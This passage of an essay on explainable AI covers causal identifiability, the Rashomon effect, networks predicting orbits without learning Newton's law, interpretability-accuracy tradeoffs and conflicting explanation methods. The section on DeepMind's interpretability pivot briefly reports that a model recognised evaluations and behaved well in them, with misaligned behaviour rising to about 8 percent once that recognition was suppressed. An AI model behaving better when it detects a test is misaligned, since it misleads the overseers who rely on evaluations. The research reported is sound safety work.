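For a larger test, Gjølbye and colleagues used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 synthetic images. In each image, small block shapes on a noisy background determine the class. In some versions the noise is smoothed, so a model can use background pixels to help remove noise from the shapes. The right explanation is known because the researchers placed the shapes themselves. PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods and highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels on the non-linear tasks. However, the researchers tuned the settings of all the methods on other images from the same benchmark, which a hospital couldn't do with real scans because the right explanations aren't known.

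The example with two signals also exposes a gap in the association property. Knowing only s₁ + d doesn't help predict the label, because s₂ is equally likely to have either sign, and the same is true of s₂ − d. Each of the three features is therefore independent of the label, so a method that strictly obeyed the property would give none of them any importance, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that interactions need further work. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

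## Whether accurate prediction reveals the process behind the data

The two data distributions in Haufe and colleagues' example have the same best model, but anyone with the training data could tell them apart. In harder cases, two different processes produce exactly the same data, so collecting more of it doesn't help distinguish them.

### Two worlds with the same data

In world A, X causes Y:

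X = U₁

Y = 0.5X + U₂

In world B, Y causes X:

Y = U₁

X = 0.5Y + U₂

In both worlds, U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0, with variance 1 for U₁ and 0.75 for U₂. X and Y are then standard normal variables with correlation 0.5 in both worlds, and their joint distribution is the same.

The best predictor of Y from X is therefore also the same in both worlds, f(x) = 0.5x, with an expected squared error of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. But if someone sets X to 2, the mean of Y moves to 1 in world A and stays at 0 in world B, because X doesn't affect Y there.

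An explanation method that uses only f and the data must give the same result in both worlds. SHAP, for instance, gives the input X = 2 a score of 1. That score correctly describes f in both worlds, but as a claim about X's effect on Y, it is true only in A. So an explanation's fidelity to the data-generating process can't be a property of the model alone, or even of the model and its training data.

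Some kinds of noise leave traces of the causal direction in the data, but the normal distributions in this example do not. Often the data only narrow the candidates to what Karimi calls a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same statistical dependencies. The simplest such class consists of "X causes Y" and "Y causes X".

### Breiman's many good models

The two worlds share one best predictor. The Rashomon effect is the reverse problem, in which one dataset has many predictors that are about equally good. Breiman named it after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same facts.

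An analyst who wants the best linear regression using five out of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many of them usually have a test error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three equations. Only variable 8 appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Other kinds of model have the same problem. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions that had about the same test error but each "gave a different picture".

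This seems hard to reconcile with his belief that more accurate models give more reliable information about nature. Part of the explanation is that he used multiplicity as an argument against his opponents. Two statisticians can fit different models that both pass the standard checks, and pass-or-fail checks can't rank them. Test error can, so it at least eliminates models that clearly do worse. He suggested averaging the models that remain tied. In a study of toxic chemicals that he cites, an average of many logistic regressions, each cut from 15 variables to four, was more accurate and more stable than a single one. He called this "one possible fix" and said the problem needed serious attention.

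Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of one equation from thousands, but the average may be no closer to the mechanism than the individual equations are. In world B, averaging any number of excellent predictors still gives roughly 0.5x. Breiman was right that poor predictive accuracy can discredit an account of the data, but he had no method for choosing among accounts that predict well.

*Breiman's two cultures* (2021), a commentary on Breiman's paper, proposes combining flexible predictors with mechanistic models derived from scientific theory, such as differential equations. It suggests that these hybrids can resolve the Rashomon effect. They might, but the grounds for choosing between equally accurate models would then come from the theory rather than from predictive accuracy.

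### The same pipeline, trained twice

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the deep learning version of this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

People often blame a model's failures in use on a mismatch between the training data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The most accurate predictor for those images has to use the ink, just as the one for the pneumonia records has to use asthma. If this mismatch were the whole problem, any two networks trained in the same way should have the same faults.

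D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The retrained networks had equivalent accuracy on held-out data. The researchers then gave them stress tests, such as distorted images or separate scores for different groups of patients. Performance fell much less in some networks than in others, whereas the mismatch account predicts that all would get worse by the same amount. This happened in every application they tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

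Two developers who run the same code may therefore end up with networks that rely on different shortcuts, and a correct explanation of one network could be wrong about the other. But if many predictors are equally accurate, one of them may also have the right structure, so developers may be able to require that structure without losing accuracy.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines how this affects comparisons between models. It points out that in medical imaging, two runs of the same model with different seeds can differ by a statistically significant amount, so a new model's lead over an old one may be partly luck. The paper uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence researchers need to claim that one model is better.

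### A network that predicts orbits

Stress tests show that equally accurate models differ, but not whether any of them has found the true mechanism. Researchers can test that directly if they already know the mechanism. Kepler used ellipses to predict the positions of planets decades before Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force law.

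They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict where each body would be next. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet had stayed where it was.

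To test what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalised from a few examples of new tasks, a method they call an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of a solar system depends on its current state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of this state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had organised orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for orbits in very similar states, and similar answers for orbits in very different ones.

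The researchers also tested for the law of gravitation itself, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r². They trained the network further on examples of the true force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which doesn't mention distance at all. The search method was not at fault. When the researchers gave the true state to a very simple predictor, which used only the two most similar examples, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

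A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a network that had learned the law of gravity perfectly could still fail the test because it couldn't work out the force on a planet of unknown mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the further training. The masses are constant within a system, so the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

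Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that the networks instead learn enough about the board to identify the legal next moves. After training on the moves of 20 million games, several kinds of network almost always predicted a legal next move. The researchers then trained a network to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. To predict the next move, a network only needs to distinguish boards that allow different moves, and the networks did confuse boards with the same legal moves more often than boards with different legal moves.

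Learning to predict moves evidently taught the models a good deal about the state of the board, but not all of it. When Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to judge which colour had more tiles, it was right 95.6 percent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4 percent if it had not.

The probe can only test for a law that someone has already written down, which limits its use in fields where people hope a predictive model will discover something new. In *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an MIT article about the research, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

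### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the positions to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. With positions represented this poorly, the network can't accurately calculate distances, which it needs to calculate the force.

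They then trained networks on simpler orbits, using the coordinates themselves and adding noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions each network could use. Newton's equation determines a planet's next position from its current position and velocity, so two recent positions are enough. To see what each network computed, they looked for linear formulas that recovered various quantities from its internal activity.

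A network that used the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less precisely, at about 0.9. A network that used only two positions represented the force better, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

The Keplerian network made better predictions, so a developer choosing by test error would keep the network that fits ellipses and discard the one that computes forces. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Keplerian network used 100 positions rather than two, which gave it more information and made its predictions less sensitive to noise. But developers normally choose models by test error, and here the more accurate model represents less of the mechanism. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary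 but not sufficient for understanding the mechanism.

Their evidence that the second network is Newtonian is weaker than it looks from the numbers. In their simulations the sun always has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as an input. The network evidently computes the right function of position, but we can't tell from this what it would do with a heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues had also warned that a quantity may be recoverable from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. And the researchers chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, so the data alone didn't lead the network to the force.

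The test is different for general-purpose language models, because their training data already covers Newton's law of gravitation and they only need to recognise where it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times. They also gave the force at ten of those times, labelled only as an "outcome", and asked the models for the values at the other times. Most of the answers were poor.

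Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, describes an informal test of ChatGPT Pro. He simulated 30 years of observations of the sun and a planet like Mars, removed the labels and told the model that the data came from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had combined two circles, which amounts to circular orbits around the sun, but it never reached ellipses. When he told it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes checking and agreed that the data supported that answer. He allows that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere, but his impression is that the task was solvable and the model wasn't capable enough. The test was small, and developers have since released much stronger models, so it is weak evidence about current models.

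### When accuracy is evidence of mechanism

A defender of prediction can say that all these tests of accuracy were too narrow. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), a blog post about the orbit experiments, Ziming Liu argues that many different internal models can do equally well on a single task. He thinks varied tasks would favour Newton's laws over fitting ellipses, because the laws still work for chaotic systems and fitting ellipses doesn't.

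Setting X ourselves can tell the two worlds apart, although no amount of ordinary data could. Suppose we set X to 2 and keep using the predictor 0.5x, which predicts that Y is 1. In world A, its expected squared error is still 0.75. In world B, Y still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the error rises to 1 + 1 = 2. A few dozen trials would be plenty to detect the difference.

Sometimes a change of environment can replace the experiment. Suppose an extra source of noise at a second site raises the variance of X from 1 to 4. In world A, Y still depends on X in the same way, and the original predictor's error remains 0.75. In world B, that predictor's error doubles to 1.5, and the best predictor becomes 0.125x. World A could still be consistent with the larger error if the second site had also changed the effect of X on Y. But if changes usually affect one mechanism at a time, as Karimi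 argues, this explanation becomes less plausible with each new site that requires it.

This also shows a drawback of Breiman's advice to gather new data and refit the model when conditions change. Refitting keeps the predictions accurate, but a developer who does it routinely may overlook that the change from 0.5 to 0.125 means her equation never described how Y comes about.

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (this is Jun Liu, not Ziming), work out how far the defence can go. They compare two laws for the pull towards a fixed centre at distance r:

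inverse-square attraction: a = 1/r²

a spring-like force: a = r

An object that circles the centre at distance 1 and speed 1 moves the same way under both laws, so even a perfect recording of that orbit, however long, can't show which law is true. But if someone releases the object from rest at distance 2, the initial pull is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.138. Suppose each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two laws are equally likely beforehand. The best possible guess is wrong half the time after any number of recordings of the circular orbit, but 24.5 percent of the time after one release and 0.3 percent after 16.

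They prove a general version of this result. Call two laws equivalent if every experiment that the researcher can perform gives the same expected readings under both. If κ is the largest distance between two equivalent laws, measured by how much their equations differ over the region of interest, then no method can guarantee an expected squared error below

κ²/4,

whatever the model and however much data it gets. If κ is 0, so that some available experiment separates every pair of different laws, then enough experiments can bring the error as close to 0 as the researcher likes. This second half assumes that the true law belongs to a known and suitably limited class of candidates.

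Intervening is not always enough to make κ zero. Suppose a researcher controls the input to a system that responds with unknown strength g, and she measures the response with an instrument of unknown sensitivity c. If g were twice as large and c half as large, she would get the same readings for every input. She can therefore predict the readings perfectly without learning g. To learn it, she has to calibrate the instrument on an object whose true value she knows.

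Accuracy is therefore good evidence for a mechanism when rival mechanisms predict different results for the test cases and the model gets those results right without refitting. It is evidence only against those rivals, and only within the range of conditions tested. Vafa and colleagues' model predicted orbits with an R² of 0.9999, but this was weak evidence that it had learned Newton's law. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so someone who knew only how to continue ellipses could have done just as well. Three bodies of similar mass would be a harder test, since their paths are generally not ellipses.

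## Whether understandable models lose accuracy and whether they help people

Choosing Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network over the Keplerian one would have meant accepting worse predictions. People who ask for readable models may face the same tradeoff. Researchers can measure how much accuracy a readable model would give up, and test whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works.

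### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes partly on the grounds that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on tabular data with meaningful features. Tabular data have a row for each case and a column for each feature, such as age or number of prior offences. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. For example, if a complex model makes 20 fewer mistakes per 100 cases than guessing the same answer every time would, a simple model with 90 percent of its power makes 18 fewer.

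*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) uses Breiman's Rashomon effect to explain why an accurate model can also be simple. If the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one make up a big enough share of a large family, and simple models are scattered throughout that family, then at least one of the accurate models is probably simple.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a reason to expect many good models when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a model is wrong in a share L of cases, and chance then flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. The model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome didn't flip, or if it was right before and the outcome did flip:

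L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

If a complex model has 6 percent error without noise and a simple one has 10 percent, then at ρ = 0.2 their errors rise to 23.6 and 26 percent, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. An analyst then needs almost three times as many test cases to be sure that the complex model is better. Noise also leads flexible models to fit random patterns in the training data, so an analyst who chooses by held-out error tends to end up with a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one.

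This makes Rudin's claim most plausible for outcomes such as rearrest or loan default, which depend on many things that nobody records. But if the gap shrinks because clerks enter the wrong outcomes, the complex model is still 4 points better at predicting what really happened, and accuracy measured against the records understates its advantage.

### How large the gap is now

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. That rules out the idea that an interpretable model must always be less accurate, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital should expect to lose on average by using one.

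*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which has the same form as the additive pneumonia model, was the most accurate. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the EBM's accuracy was not significantly different from that of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. On the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM was slightly ahead, and most of the other methods were too close to rank. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced trees that were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but it took longer.

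None of the 16 methods was a black box, so this comparison helps someone choose among readable models but doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box. For small trees, the loss may be considerable, as Breiman found when he compared single trees with forests.

The best current evidence on cost comes from TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial data and datasets with other faults. They rank methods by Elo, a rating system in which a lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. A second measure is the shortfall, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as

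(error of the method − error of the best method) / error of the method

averaged over the datasets. A shortfall of 20 percent means that the best method's error was, on average, 20 percent lower.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 99 entries as of late October 2026. Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model, had the highest Elo. Such a model has already been trained on many other tables, and it predicts for a new one by taking labelled cases as part of its input, without further training. LightGBM is a widely used form of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

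| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Shortfall, all 51 | Shortfall, 38 classification datasets | Shortfall, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |

The readable EBM has a higher overall rating than the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction. The ratings suggest that the EBM would beat LightGBM on about 29 percent of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on about 2 percent. On a classification task where the EBM has an AUC of 0.900, the average shortfalls imply an AUC of roughly 0.903 for LightGBM and 0.917 for Kumo-Tabular.

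So Rudin's claim holds up well in comparisons with boosted trees, at least for classification, and less well in comparisons with the newest foundation models. A gap of 0.017 is small for many purposes, but it is slightly larger than the full 0.015 spread among the models that Caruana and colleagues compared on the pneumonia data.

TabArena may understate or overstate how much accuracy understandable models lose. It normally trains most methods eight times on different parts of the data and combines the results, so a single EBM that a doctor could read would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests. But Erickson and colleagues left out datasets that raised obvious ethical concerns, which may have removed the kind of criminal-justice data on which simple models do well. They also chose only tasks for which a random split into training and test cases makes sense, so the results don't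 show which models hold up when conditions change. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on later periods and new groups. Kumo-Tabular came first there too, for both classification and regression, but the results Cheng and colleagues print include no additive model.

Developers may be able to use foundation models to build better models that people can read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model from a new dataset in one step. The network is a black box, but anyone can read the curves and work out the predictions from them.

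### Images, language and the advice to lawmakers

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin and others still extend her claim to images in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). They call the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model a false one, and cite computer vision networks that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. One well-known kind compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird by how closely its head and wing resemble those of known species. Users can see which parts the network matched, but they can't follow how it computes the resemblance, because that computation is done by a deep network. Such a model therefore explains more than a saliency map does, but much less than a rule list. For general-purpose language models,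 nobody has a readable alternative of similar ability.

Some laws require explanations whether or not a readable model is available. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, discuss a Canadian bill, which has since lapsed, that would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction. They argue that post-hoc explanations can't meet such a demand, both because several may fit the same decision and because they come after the fact. They also call these explanations "insincere-by-design", because a separate algorithm produces them without necessarily using the model's actual grounds. They conclude that such explanations often can't help people plan, learn the real reasons for a decision, or judge whether they are right to blame anyone for it.

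The charge that explanations aren't unique is the weakest of the three. Ana, the loan applicant, could have reversed the bank's decision with either a higher income or a clean payment record, and both explanations are true and useful. The charge of insincerity is harder to answer. Babic and Cohen cite a rule in American administrative law that a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Even a good reason doesn't count if somebody thought of it later, and a stand-in model that reproduces a bank's decisions can supply only after-the-fact reasons.

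They advise lawmakers to face the trade-off "head on". If a law requires real reasons, it should require an interpretable model, and lawmakers should admit that this may reduce accuracy. Citing the TabArena results, a regulator who restricted lenders to additive models could say that these models are usually only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, that the gap with the newest models is larger, and that she thinks the reasons are worth the loss.

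Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, think regulators will face this choice less often than people suppose. They say a real trade-off exists only when two aims can't both be met and the choice between them is hard, meaning that each option is better in some respect and neither is clearly better overall. They argue that once we know where and why a model will be used, we can often find one that meets both aims, or see that one option is better on grounds of knowledge alone, without weighing moral values. This is plausible for a scientist who wants to learn from the model, but less so for a lender, because better predictions mostly benefit the lender and applicants in general, while the reasons for a decision matter to the people it refuses. How much accuracy to give up for their sake is a moral question, even when everyone agrees on how accurate each model is.

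### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on whether readable models help their users, published in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. It was either clear, with its features and weights on the screen, or a black box that showed only the predicted price. Another group had no model.

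The researchers designed the two models to make the same predictions, and everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the model looked rather than its accuracy.

Participants first studied some apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each new apartment, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers used these answers to measure how well people could simulate the model, how closely they followed it, and whether they corrected it when it was badly wrong.

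People who saw the clear model with two features were best at simulating it, as the researchers expected. A clear model with eight features gave no such advantage, which supports Lipton's point that a linear model isn't interpretable just because it is linear.

Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely, even though most would have made better estimates if they had. The result was the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels, in case New York prices had confused people, and in an experiment where participants gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the model's.

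The third and most surprising result involved apartments with odd layouts, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. Participants who saw a clear model corrected this mistake less than those who saw a black box, even though they could see that the model added a large sum for every bathroom. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in the last experiment by adding a message that pointed out what was unusual about an apartment, and the clear model no longer put people at a disadvantage.

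People in the pneumonia project did find a dangerous mistake because they could read the model, but their task was quite different. They examined the model before anyone used it, had plenty of time, and could ask doctors about anything odd. The apartment participants were not property experts, and they had to judge one case after another with the model's workings in view. So the experiments are good evidence against showing every user a model's weights and expecting them to catch its errors, but they provide little evidence about whether experts should inspect a model before it is used.

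### What the meta-analyses found

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied only one task. Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, bear on whether explanations improve decisions. The right comparison is between people who see a prediction with an explanation and people who see the prediction alone. If researchers instead compare the first group with people who get no help, the measured benefit of the explanation includes the benefit of the prediction.

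*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with an AI's prediction and an explanation than without any help, but that adding the explanation to the prediction had no detectable effect. Haag (2025) reached much the same conclusion about classification tasks in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*. The type of explanation made little difference, but the apparent benefit varied with a study's risk of bias, which is a reason for caution about the more encouraging results.

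Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI system to people alone and the system alone. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. They did not differ significantly between experiments that provided explanations and those that didn't, although we would expect explanations to reduce the losses if they helped people see when to overrule the system.

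An average effect near zero can include explanations that help and others that harm. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people solved mazes with the help of an AI system that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. They didn't help when checking an answer with the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. Most feature attributions don't make answers much easier to check. For example, telling a doctor that age contributed 0.35 to a risk score doesn't give her an easy way to find out whether the patient will die.

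These experiments also test only part of what people want from explanations. Martens and colleagues list purposes such as getting a system adopted, justifying a decision to a customer, exposing faulty reasoning, improving the model and learning about the subject. A study that scores people on their next twenty decisions may directly measure whether explanations expose faulty reasoning, but it doesn't directly measure the others. The developers who told Moshkovitz and colleagues that explanations had helped them may have been right about their own work, even if the same explanations would not help a doctor.

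### Google DeepMind changes course

Researchers who study the insides of networks have also begun to ask whether their work is useful. In late 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for a near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says the team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks". These tasks have a measurable result and are chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

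The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero on the existing tests, but partly because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They didn't need a full account of the network to do this. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) added that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

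The other reason was the team's disappointment with its own research. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope people can interpret. The team had judged an autoencoder by how few features it used and how accurately it reproduced the original activity. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits that nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly better score meant. The team learned more by trying to use the features. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

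In this case, readability did not make models more robust. That matters outside the team because people often recommend readable models on the ground that they will hold up better when conditions change.

Some readers welcomed the change. One long-standing critic wrote that the failure of the older programme had been entirely foreseeable. Another quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that a group of researchers considers acute. If Kuhn is right, proxy tasks could give interpretability agreed tests of success. Freiesleben and König called XAI "pre-paradigmatic" because it lacked such tests.

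Others thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin trying to say what their theories would change before working them out. Defenders of the new approach replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that such steps could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever fully understands intelligence.

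*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects more specifically to judging research only by its results on a task. Methods that look inside a network take more effort than methods that don't, such as rewording the prompt. If researchers judge both kinds this way, they will keep whatever improves the score, even if it teaches nobody anything about the network. The post's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The technique's developers say the describing model could report reasoning that isn't there.

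This is a real danger, but researchers can reduce it by choosing tasks that a person can do only if she understands the network. Vafa and colleagues set such a task when they tested whether a network's predictions followed Newton's law. Páez proposes another, in which people are asked what a system would do with a new input. Someone who had only found a way to raise a score would have no particular advantage on either task.

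### Reasons people are owed

People who value understanding for its own sake can accept all these results and still want readable models. A biologist may prefer a slightly less accurate model that she can learn from, whether or not it improves her next decision. But she has reason to check that she has learned something, since people in the apartment experiments who could see every weight of the eight-feature model still couldn't simulate it well.

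The argument that people are owed explanations doesn't depend on explanations leading to better decisions either. Ana's right to know why the bank refused her is like a defendant's right to know the grounds of a verdict, which he keeps even if he would have lost the appeal anyway. A meta-analysis of how well people classify reviews or X-rays therefore can't refute the argument. Under this argument, as under the Court of Justice's ruling, the bank must give Ana its real reasons in a form she can understand. It can give real reasons by using a model it can read, but to make them understandable it has to find out from applicants whether its letters make sense to them.

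Honoring her right also puts some other applicants at a disadvantage. If the bank uses an additive model instead of the best black box, it will rank borrowers a little less accurately and, at the same rate of lending, will usually refuse a few more people who would have repaid. Those people will also get real reasons, but they would have got the loan with the black box.

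## Whether formal results leave room for a definition without context

The bank can give Ana its real reasons only if there is a fact about what they were. If it used a two-term scoring rule, there clearly is. If it used a large model, it has to extract the reasons by some method, and different methods can give different reasons. If we could derive the one correct explanation mathematically from the model alone, the bank would know what to tell her, and explainability would be a property of the model after all.

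### Six explanations of one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Most considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features, ranked the top features differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One data scientist recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

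Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same rank in both explanations. The team compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores) and four methods based on slopes. The plain gradient is the slope at the case, and SmoothGrad averages the slopes at many noisy copies of it. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case, then multiplies each average by the feature's difference from its baseline value.

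For a neural network trained on the seven COMPAS features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001. Some of the measures are hard to interpret alone. For example, any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement on the COMPAS data can't fall below 0.6.

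The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Methods can give different results even for the formula Ana's bank uses, which is income in thousands of pounds minus 15 times the number of missed payments. Ana earns £30,000. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000. The gradient for income is +1, because each extra thousand pounds raises her score by one point. Her SHAP score for income is 30 − 40 = −10, because she earns less than average. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives +30. All three numbers are correct, and anyone who knows the average can calculate the gradient from the SHAP score, since −10/(30 − 40) = 1.

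*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. Developers could then get explanations that agree, but they would have to change the model to do so, and agreement would not show that any of the explanations answers the user's question.

### Why every simple explanation fails somewhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show why the methods disagree. They prove that eight popular methods, including the six above, all do the same kind of thing. Each approximates the model f near a case x₀ by a simpler function g from some class G, usually the linear functions:

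g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

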